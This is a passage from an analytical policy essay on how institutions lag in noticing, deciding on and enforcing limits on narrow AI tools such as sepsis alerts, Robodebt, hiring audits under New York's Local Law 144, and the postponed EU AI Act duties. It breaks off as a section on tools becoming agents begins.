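An organisation that depends on a tool may be right to keep using it even when it is faulty. Suppose a sepsis alert has become less accurate and now catches 140 of a hospital's 200 cases. If nurses on regular rounds would catch 130 without it, switching it off means missing ten more patients. If the hospital has since cut its night staff and the remaining nurses would catch only 90, switching it off means missing 50 more. The hospital then has a much stronger reason to keep the alert, even though the alert is no better. The nurses may also have lost some of their skill at spotting sepsis unaided. Keeping a fallback costs money every year, and the spending looks wasteful when the hospital doesn't need it.

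Managers who approved the purchase of a tool may find it hard to give up, even though continuing to use it won't recover the money already spent. In government, stopping can also mean admitting that past decisions were wrong. At its height, Robodebt sent out 20,000 letters a week, so each week of delay added to the refunds the government would owe if it ever admitted the error. The government had also already included the savings in its budget. Organisations that kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after a better version came out may have a milder form of this problem, because changing over takes work and no single day's delay seems to matter.

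Often nobody both knows that a tool should be stopped and has the authority to stop it. The lawyers who doubted Robodebt couldn't cancel it. Tribunal members could cancel a debt but not the scheme, and their decisions weren't published, so other people with similar debts couldn't easily use them. Cabinet could have rejected the scheme, but the proposal it approved didn't mention averaging. In a hospital, the staff who notice a tool's faults may have no say over the contract.

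A hospital can reduce this problem before launch by naming one person who may suspend the tool and agreeing on what would trigger a suspension. For example, the alert could stop automatically if its measured sensitivity fell below 65%, unless that person recorded a reason for keeping it. A small hospital's rule should also cover signs that appear sooner, such as missing laboratory data. Staff should also occasionally work a shift without the alert to check that the fallback works.

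### Liability and contracts

Detroit paid Robert Williams in the face-recognition case, and the Australian government paid the people it had wrongly pursued. Paying for mistakes gives a deployer a reason to stop using a bad tool, but a company that supplied the tool often knows more about the fault. Product liability can move some of the cost to the developer. Under the EU's revised rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove the developer was negligent. A developer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. But the rules only cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't compensate someone for a false debt.

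The US Supreme Court has largely shielded medical devices with premarket approval from state-law claims, but not devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices take. Courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

Liability can also have bad effects. If a company pays only for faults it knew about, its monitoring records become evidence against it, so it may prefer not to monitor. A legal duty to monitor would remove that advantage. Liability may also make hospitals reluctant to switch off an alert. If a patient's sepsis then goes unnoticed, the patient can point to a deliberate decision, whereas if the alert was on but missed the sepsis, the hospital can say that it followed common practice.

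A contract that caps the developer's liability and makes clinicians responsible for checking every output lets the developer collect its fee while other people bear most of the losses from errors. A hospital that signs a five-year contract at $200,000 a year and gives up on the tool after two years still owes $600,000, unless the contract lets it leave early. The hospital could negotiate a right to leave if the tool's accuracy on its own patients, measured over enough cases to rule out bad luck, falls below an agreed level. It could also require the developer to keep the previous version available and to warn every customer when one of them finds a serious fault. Large hospital systems can probably get such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard contract unless it buys together with others.

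## Why deployment outruns institutions

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before the Michigan researchers published their test in 2021. Policy writers call this the pacing problem, in which a technology spreads faster than the institutions that govern it can respond.

Some of the lag is deliberate. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, Margan explains that regulators often wait because an early rule might stifle a useful technology or waste effort on one that soon disappears. Other causes are harder to defend. Several agencies may have to agree on who is responsible for a product, and some companies grow as fast as they can while the law is unclear, then enlist their customers to lobby against a ban. This last tactic is nicknamed "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, a former head of Uber.

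### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the problem with waiting to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A narrow tool is easier to judge early than most technologies. For example, a hospital can test a sepsis alert on old records before using it. But those records can't show how the hospital will respond to having the alert. If it cuts its night staff, the alert becomes hard to remove, as Collingridge would expect. A laboratory can likewise measure how often face recognition software picks the wrong face, but not how often detectives will treat a match as an identification.

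The dilemma is worst for a protein-design program with open weights, which may never have an early period in which control is easy.

### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

An institution's response time is the sum of three delays. Someone must notice the problem and produce evidence of it, someone with authority must then decide what to do, and the people who use the tool must then comply.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Enforcing |
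|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | About 3 years, from release to the Michigan study | About 1 year, until Epic released a new version | More than 3 years, with over 100 organisations still using the old version in 2025 |
| Robodebt | None, since government lawyers had doubts before it began | About 5 years | Immediate for new debts, longer for refunds |
| The EU's high-risk duties | Before the proposal of April 2021 | 39 months, until the AI Act entered into force | 40 months, until the duties apply to hiring, police face recognition and other listed purposes |

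Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay for Epic's model. It would have done little about Robodebt, where the delay lay in deciding.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the use of a tool doubles every d months, and the whole response takes L months. By the time the response arrives, use has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If use doubles every six months (d = 6), it grows to 64 times its starting level over a 36-month delay and 8 times over an 18-month delay, so halving the delay cuts the final level of use by a factor of eight. If each of the three delays takes 12 months, each multiplies use by four, and shortening any of them by six months halves the final level.

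The number of people affected along the way matters too. Total use during the delay, measured in months of use at the starting level, is

(d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

This comes to about 545 for the 36-month delay and 61 for the 18-month one. If the tool harms a fixed share of the people it is used on, it harms about nine times as many people with the longer delay.

The model fails when the tool begins to run out of new users. Use can't grow 64-fold if more than one in 64 potential users, or about 1.6%, already has the tool. A more realistic S-shaped curve assumes that the ratio of users to non-users doubles every d months. The curve looks like ordinary doubling early on and flattens later.

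| Share of potential users at the start | After 18 months | After 36 months | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 60 times |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 28 times |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 4.7 times |

A tool's use grows by the largest factor during a given delay when the tool is still rare, which is also when regulators have the least evidence about it. Use can keep growing after the number of users levels off, because a hospital that extends its alert from one ward to ten still counts as a single user. The model also doesn't capture sudden changes, such as when a company whose software is already in 400 hospitals switches on a new feature in all of them overnight.

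### How fast AI is spreading

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. At first it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation.

In November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms about their use of AI in any business function. The old wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The first result under the new wording was 17.3%. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) found that reported use was 47% higher under the new question in professional services and 159% higher in manufacturing. Most of the apparent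 rise between the two series comes from the change in wording rather than from firms newly taking up AI.

The figure then rose to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultant Kent Applied. The survey changed again after that. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, because of an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

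If a share grows from s₀ to s₁ in t months, its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(s₁ / s₀). The table gives doubling times for the Census figures and the FDA's list of AI medical devices. The two rows for the 2025–26 question use 12-week averages because results from single surveys fluctuate.

| What is counted | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services, January 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% | 10% | 18 months |
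| US firms using AI in any function, late 2025 to autumn 2026 | 17.9% | 23.3% | 22 months |
| Health care and social assistance firms, same question and period | 20.7% | 25.0% | 30 months |
| AI devices on the FDA's list, September 2025 to September 2026 | 1,451 | 1,614 | 78 months |

All of these take much longer than six months to double. If use doubles every 22 months, it grows about threefold during a response that takes 36 months, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every six months. But these are averages over many products, and a single product can spread much faster than its category.

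The averages also mix narrow tools with general chatbots. The Census question gives machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, alongside virtual agents. Chatbots probably account for much of the recent growth. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 86% of AI users had a standalone chatbot and 54% used AI features inside software they already had (The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026)). Those businesses had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they aren't typical.

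### Hospitals, note-taking and unapproved tools

The evidence on narrow tools is clearer in hospitals. Chang and colleagues analysed a survey that found predictive AI in 66% of US hospitals in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Among the hospitals that had it, billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses, up by about 25 and 16 percentage points. But the most common use was already a high-stakes one. More than nine in ten of these hospitals used predictive AI to identify inpatients who were likely to get worse.

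Automated note-taking has spread much faster. The software drafts a doctor's notes by listening to the consultation, and in the United States it generally doesn't need FDA clearance. The Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' group in northern California, introduced it in October 2023. The group reported in *NEJM Catalyst* that 3,442 of its doctors had tried the software within ten weeks, and that by the end of 2024, 7,260 had used it in more than 2.5 million visits. If another doctor prescribes from a note, a wrong word in it can matter as much as a missed alarm, so ease of adoption is a poor guide to how much harm a tool can do.

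Staff can also adopt AI without telling anyone. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found considerable unapproved use. In one, by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they had brought their own tools. Some of their employers may have had no objection, or no rule on the subject. In the Goldman Sachs survey of August 2026, 74% of owners who used AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026).

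Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high rates themselves. But hidden use is still a problem for control. If a nurse pastes a patient's results into a personal chatbot account, the hospital has no log of the question or the reply, so it may never notice a mistake.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of runaway deployment confuses several things. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, the decision to use a product, and its spread through society. Invention can be sudden, but they think the later steps take decades, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences.

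Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a list of about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do and help decide how to treat them, such as tools for criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most of these still use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. They think safety is a major reason. A complex model is hard to test for every situation in which it will be used, so organisations hold back from using one. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only gradually.

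They also argue that institutions can respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new limits on trading. Even where safety isn't at stake, organisations change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

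Much of the recent data supports them, provided that one separates having a tool from using it regularly and depending on it.

| Stage | What it means for a sepsis alert | Recent figures for AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers show that a method works | Often very fast |
| Purchase | A hospital buys the alert or switches it on | 24.6% of US firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, October 2026 |
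| Routine use | Nurses respond to it on every shift | 12% of US workers used generative AI daily, November 2025 |
| Reliance | The hospital would struggle without it | 15% of firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core work, August 2026 |

The figure for firms only roughly measures purchases, since it also counts firms that use free tools. It also depends heavily on whether one counts firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* compares two estimates from late 2025, in which 18% of firms used AI but 78% of the workforce was employed by a firm that did. The gap exists partly because large firms are few, employ most people and adopt more AI, and partly because the estimates used different questions and samples. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports a smaller gap within a single survey, in which 18% of firms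 used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Actual use is modest, however one counts firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Of their firms, 69% had adopted AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. The FDA's list also fits the argument, growing by only about 11% a year.

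The sepsis model fits less well. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to illustrate how hard it is to test a complex model, but hospitals adopted it without waiting for an independent test. It also wasn't especially complex, since it multiplied each input by a fixed weight, much like the old techniques on their list, and Robodebt needed only division. So the slow arrival of modern methods in high-stakes work doesn't show that organisations are being careful, because they may be using older methods carelessly.

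Buying an AI tool can also take almost no effort. Most hospitals with predictive AI use models from their health records vendor, so adopting another one may just mean changing a setting. Some organisations whose mistakes can kill people are trying to speed up deployment. In January 2026, the Pentagon required the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, according to *The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Enow, a public policy student. A culture of safety didn't prevent that order, although it concerns general models, and making a model available is a long way from letting it choose targets.

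The strongest reason for caution about their argument is that a tool can harm people before organisations depend on it. A single face search was enough to get Robert Williams arrested. If organisations come to depend on tools slowly, regulators have more time before a bad tool becomes difficult to remove, which eases the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. But slow dependence does much less to protect the first people the tool is used on.

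Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that advanced AI will enter the riskiest work more slowly than headlines suggest. For narrow tools, though, that delay depends on someone enforcing safety requirements. They cite FDA supervision and the EU's AI Act as examples of rules that slow adoption, but the EU has since postponed most of the relevant part of the Act.

### How the AI Act's dates moved

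| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position, days after OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
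| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed purposes, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

ChatGPT arrived while lawmakers were still drafting, which forced them to work out rules for general-purpose models. Writers on the pacing problem often describe this kind of change in the technology being regulated. For narrow tools, the delay came mainly from the institutions and procedures needed for enforcement. Changing technology doesn't explain that delay, because a hiring program or a sepsis alert raised much the same issues in 2021 as in 2026.

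The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates, attributes the change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems. It states that without these standards, authorities and systems, companies would face much higher costs than expected. Developers need the standards to know what counts as "appropriate" accuracy. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but that enforcement can start in practice only once member states have set them up.

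Competitiveness was another motive. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as part of a wider programme to simplify European law and help businesses grow. The EU could move quickly when it wanted to. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and the law took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Parliament and the Council gave their final approval within two weeks of each other in June (datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026)).

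European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the change. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) objects that developers can sell harmful systems for longer without the full safeguards, in areas such as policing, health and employment where AI is already in use. It also criticises the lack of a proper impact assessment and argues that reopening a law before it applies invites powerful companies to treat implementation as a second chance to weaken it. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), backed by 41 organisations and experts, makes similar demands.

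The missing standards are a fair reason for some delay, since a duty that nobody knows how to meet mostly produces paperwork. But the EU and its member states were responsible for much of the preparation that wasn't done, and some of the harm from the delay falls on people screened by hiring programs. The amount of harm depends on how fast such tools spread. If use doubled every 22 months, like AI use among US firms, the extra 16 months would mean 1.7 times as many users when the duties begin as there would have been without the delay. If use doubled every six months, there would be more than six times as many. Medical devices are a milder case because they still need a safety assessment under older EU law.

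A less noticed provision lets developers keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if they lawfully sold even one unit of it before the new date and don't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway, but a hiring program first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt products. The exemption also gives them a reason to keep an old design, even when a better one would make fewer mistakes.

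Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission now expects to open its public register of high-risk systems only in the second half of 2027. Until then, outsiders will have trouble seeing which systems are in use.

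## Rules designed to adapt faster

Regulators can respond to changes in a tool without waiting for a new law each time. They can supervise trials, allow wider use only as good results come in, leave technical details to standards that committees can revise, put an end date on a rule, or require regular audits. Public buyers can also set their own conditions. Each method is meant to shorten the delay in noticing a problem, deciding what to do, or enforcing the decision, but all need staff, and some have worked badly.

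### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a few months and with a limited number of users. The regulator may relax some rules or only advise on how they apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but still has to compensate anyone it harms. A sandbox mainly helps the regulator notice problems sooner, because it can see how a product fails before the product goes on general sale. The regulator's staff can also learn what evidence to request, which can speed up later decisions.

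Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial companies in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications in its first two rounds, and about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first round went on to a wider launch. Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering than companies that hadn't entered. These results show that the sandbox helped companies attract investors, but not whether customers were any safer.

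The UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock is a sandbox for medical AI. Its pilot, which ended in 2025, used a handful of products to study how to explain predictions to clinicians, catch false statements in generated text, and monitor products after release. The results were mainly practical lessons about testing. With so few products and no comparison group, the pilot couldn't show whether a sandbox makes patients safer or gets good products approved sooner.

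Sandboxes are also hard to scale, because staff have to work closely with each company. The FDA's list of AI devices grew by 163 in the year to September 2026. A sandbox that took 20 products a year would have covered about one in eight of the additions.

### A staged rollout for the sepsis alert

In a staged rollout, a tool goes to a few sites first and to more only if it performs well there. This limits the harm while people are still looking for faults. If the developer and the hospitals agree beforehand on a result that stops the expansion, they also avoid much of the delay in deciding whether to stop.

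Suppose 400 hospitals use a sepsis alert that catches 80% of cases. The developer has a new version that should catch just as many with fewer false alarms, but because of a fault that testing missed, it catches only 70%. Each hospital has five sepsis cases a week. After a stage's last case, it takes another four weeks to confirm the diagnoses, analyse the results and, if necessary, restore the old version.

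The hospitals watch sensitivity, counting only alarms that came before treatment.

| Stage | Hospitals | Cases collected | Expansion stops if the alert catches | Chance of stopping a sound version | Chance of stopping the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 160 in 8 weeks | Fewer than 120 (75%) | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 40 | 800 in 4 weeks | Fewer than 616 (77%) | 2% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 400 | 2,000 a week | Routine monitoring takes over | | |

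The faulty version misses one extra patient per hospital every two weeks. Four hospitals use it for 12 weeks, including the four-week wait, and miss 24 extra patients. One time in ten, the faulty version reaches stage 2, where 40 hospitals use it for eight weeks and miss another 160. The average is therefore about 40 extra missed patients.

| How the developer releases the faulty version | Extra missed patients |
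|---|---|
| In stages | About 40 |
| To all 400 hospitals at once, with pooled results | About 800 |
| To all 400 at once, with each hospital checking its own results for 27 weeks | 5,400 |

The 400 hospitals would see their first 160 cases within a day, so almost all of the 800 missed patients come from the four-week wait. If everyone knew the diagnoses immediately and could switch the alert off at once, a staged release and an immediate release would each miss about 16 extra patients before stopping. Staging helps because few hospitals are using the tool during the wait for results.

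Releasing in two stages does more harm when the new version is a real improvement. If a sound version caught 85% of cases instead of 80%, the waiting hospitals would miss about 1,900 patients whom the new version would have caught. The staged schedule would then miss fewer patients than an immediate release with pooled results only if the chance of a fault was above about 70%, or above about 26% when compared with hospitals checking alone. The developer could reduce the harm from waiting by starting with 40 hospitals, which would collect 160 cases in under a week.

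The first hospitals should also resemble the rest, because a version that passes in four academic hospitals could fail in rural ones. A developer could include the schedule in a predetermined change control plan, so that the FDA would review the stopping rule before anyone saw the results.

### Revisable standards and expiry dates

A legislature can require "appropriate" accuracy, as the EU did, and leave the details to a technical standard. A committee can then revise the standard without a new vote in parliament, which should make decisions faster. For example, after the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, a committee could have ruled that alarms raised after treatment no longer count as correct predictions. But a law that relies on standards can't work properly until they exist, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were late.

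A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This shortens the time an outdated rule stays in force, because legislators have to act to keep it rather than to remove it. Utah's 2024 law on disclosing the use of AI was due to expire in 2025, but the legislature extended it to 2027. Sunset clauses also leave companies unsure whether a rule will last, and a useful protection can disappear because legislators are busy or deadlocked. Colorado adopted a milder measure in May 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

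An expiry date on a permission, such as the time-limited clearances that Lee and colleagues suggest for AI medical devices, has the opposite effect, because the tool comes off the market if nobody acts. Expiring permissions seem more useful for narrow tools than expiring rules, since the usual problem is a tool that nobody has checked for years.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Mandatory audits should shorten the delay in noticing problems, and New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether they do. The city passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two rounds of public comment and two postponements. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion.

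An employer that uses such a tool must do three things, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains:

1. Hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity.
2. Publish a summary of the results on its website.
3. Tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

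impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common sign that a selection method needs investigating. The Danish recruitment program described earlier would have scored 0.699 for women if recruiters had simply taken the top of its list. Local Law 144 would have required an employer to publish that figure. But the city's guidance confirms that employers needn't act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

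*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets auditors largely decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the report discloses this.

### Why a missing notice doesn't prove a breach

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. Only 18 employers had posted an audit (about 5%) and 13 a notice (about 3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

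The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool heavily enough, so these figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke it. The tool's score has to be the only factor, count for more than any other single factor, or overrule a conclusion reached by other means. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 45%, the law doesn't apply, but an employer using the same software with those weights reversed could need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights.

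If researchers can't find an employer's audit online, the employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or have withheld a bad result. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of noncompliance, because employers may send notices to candidates directly. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count only the employers that visibly comply.

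Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with lower ratios also had good reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit may give the plaintiff evidence.

Missing audits would be more informative if the city required every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement in one public register, including employers that use no covered tool. An employer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would then have made a false statement that an inspector could check. The law currently has no central register, and it places duties on employers but not on the companies that build the tools and hold the data.

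### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

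The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence and about the data. Several of the 17 may involve the same company, so the total doesn't show that half of the companies broke the law. But these companies had at least published something. The department had generally not used its own review procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

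Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller's office found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. If the Comptroller's office is right, the department could have done more without a change in the law.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak because most test complaints were misdirected. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

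The law was still in force in November 2026, and the department has more resources to enforce it under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a 36-person research division and that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. The large cases WilmerHale describes concern delivery workers' pay, so it isn't yet clear how much of the department's effort will go into enforcing the law on hiring tools.

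### Conditions set by buyers

A city or hospital group can refuse to buy a tool unless the developer supplies test results for each type of site, keeps logs, and agrees that the contract can end early if the tool fails. These conditions can make problems easier to notice, but they mainly speed up enforcement, because a buyer can withhold payment without waiting for a regulator.

New conditions normally apply to existing contracts only at renewal. If contracts last five years and their renewal dates are spread evenly, a condition introduced today will cover a fifth of them after one year and all of them after five. Buyers also need someone who can check what the developer sends. The conditions don't protect people whose employer or hospital didn't ask for them.

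### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, covering "high-risk" systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, medical care and other services. It would have required businesses to assess each system's impact, run a programme to manage its risks and tell people when it affected an important decision. AI companies and Governor Jared Polis objected almost immediately, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. The legislature delayed the start date from February to June 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original duties never took effect.

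| Feature | Original law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |
| Impact assessments and a risk programme | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Required | Required |
| After an adverse decision | Ways to challenge it | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and, in some cases, human review |
| Protection for following recognised risk standards | Yes | Removed |

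Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new AI law. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation (National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026)), but in some cases a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem (National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026)). The attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October 2026 (Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026)).

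Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the change is smaller than it looks. Companies can't use contracts to pass on responsibility for discrimination, and they may still do the assessments to defend themselves. That could be true of large companies with good lawyers. But the original law required businesses to look for problems, whereas much of the new one depends on individuals to raise them. Someone refused a flat can ask for an explanation but can't see whether the tool rejects one group too often. New York's audits can reveal such a pattern but give that person no remedy.

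### Objections to adaptive rules

Regulators who work closely with companies may start to see problems as the companies do. In a sandbox, the regulator's staff spend months with developers and may want the trial to succeed. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to standards meetings for years, which patients' groups usually can't. Publishing the results of failed trials and paying for outsiders to take part would help. Companies can influence fixed laws too, by lobbying legislators, as they did in Colorado.

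Rules that change often also make it harder for companies to plan. A Colorado business that adopted a recognised risk standard to gain protection under the original law later lost that protection. A small developer may find yearly revisions harder to follow than one strict rule. Regulators can make planning easier by revising standards on fixed dates, say every two years, and giving companies time to adjust. Fixed rules don't guarantee certainty either, as companies found when the EU moved the dates in its AI Act.

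Democratic control is a harder problem, because deciding how many missed sepsis cases to accept in return for fewer false alarms is partly a value judgement, and voters can't remove a standards committee that gets it wrong. Until recently, they often had to pay to read the committee's standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that certain toy safety standards had to be available free of charge because they formed part of EU law. A sensible division would leave the method of measurement to the committee and let elected politicians, or a regulator that answers to them, decide who bears the errors.

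All of these methods fail if the regulator doesn't have enough staff, so a legislature that passes an adaptive law without funding reviews mostly creates paperwork. If a proper review of one hiring audit takes two days, reviewing 400 a year would take 800 working days, or about four full-time staff. That isn't much for a large city, but New York's department reviewed only 32 companies in the two years that the Comptroller examined.

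### Relying on existing law

Some of these difficulties disappear if governments rely on general law and the regulators they already have. US employers are liable for discriminatory decisions whether a person or a program made them, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains. Nobody has to decide whether the program counts as AI or how much it influenced the decision. Several federal agencies made the same point in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024).

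The weakness is that enforcement can change even when the law doesn't. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects without proof of intent. Cases about biased hiring tools are usually of this kind, because the employer may not know about the bias. The federal employment regulator also withdrew its guidance on AI that year.

Some states have strengthened their general laws instead. New York State added discriminatory effect to its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois's amended civil rights law has banned AI that discriminates in employment decisions and required employers to tell workers when they use AI in those decisions. But according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the detailed rules on notices were still a draft in June, so amending an old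 law doesn't avoid every delay. In New York City, Levine's strategy also emphasises enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)). In October, his department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology.

Courts and regulators usually enforce general law after someone has been harmed and has complained. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software was involved or how it treated other people. Published audits could supply this information, but the risk of a lawsuit discourages employers from publishing them. A legislature could encourage publication by shielding employers from some penalties if they publish an honest audit and promptly fix the problem, while still requiring them to compensate the people they rejected unfairly. For hiring tools, combining audits with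 discrimination law in this way looks better than relying on either alone.

Existing regulators do best where they can check a tool before people rely on it, as the FDA does with many medical devices. US police face recognition has no equivalent federal regulator, so general law mostly works through lawsuits like Robert Williams's, years after the arrest. General law can do even less about a protein-design program with published weights.

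## How tools become parts of agents

Most of the rules described so far apply to a product with a stated use, such as a sepsis alert that notifies a nurse. But anyone who can run the product can also connect it to other software, and the combination may plan and act even though nobody has changed the product. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people will keep building such combinations because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person, and because it learns better than a tool by choosing its own data and computation.

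### The slow human step

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person's check takes up a share h of the time spent on each case, and the tool then becomes s times as fast. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

This factor stays below 1/h, however large s becomes. If checking takes up half of the original time, no improvement in the tool can more than double the speed. The table shows a case that initially takes four minutes, two for the tool and two for the check.

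| Tool | Check | Total | Speed compared with the start | Further gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
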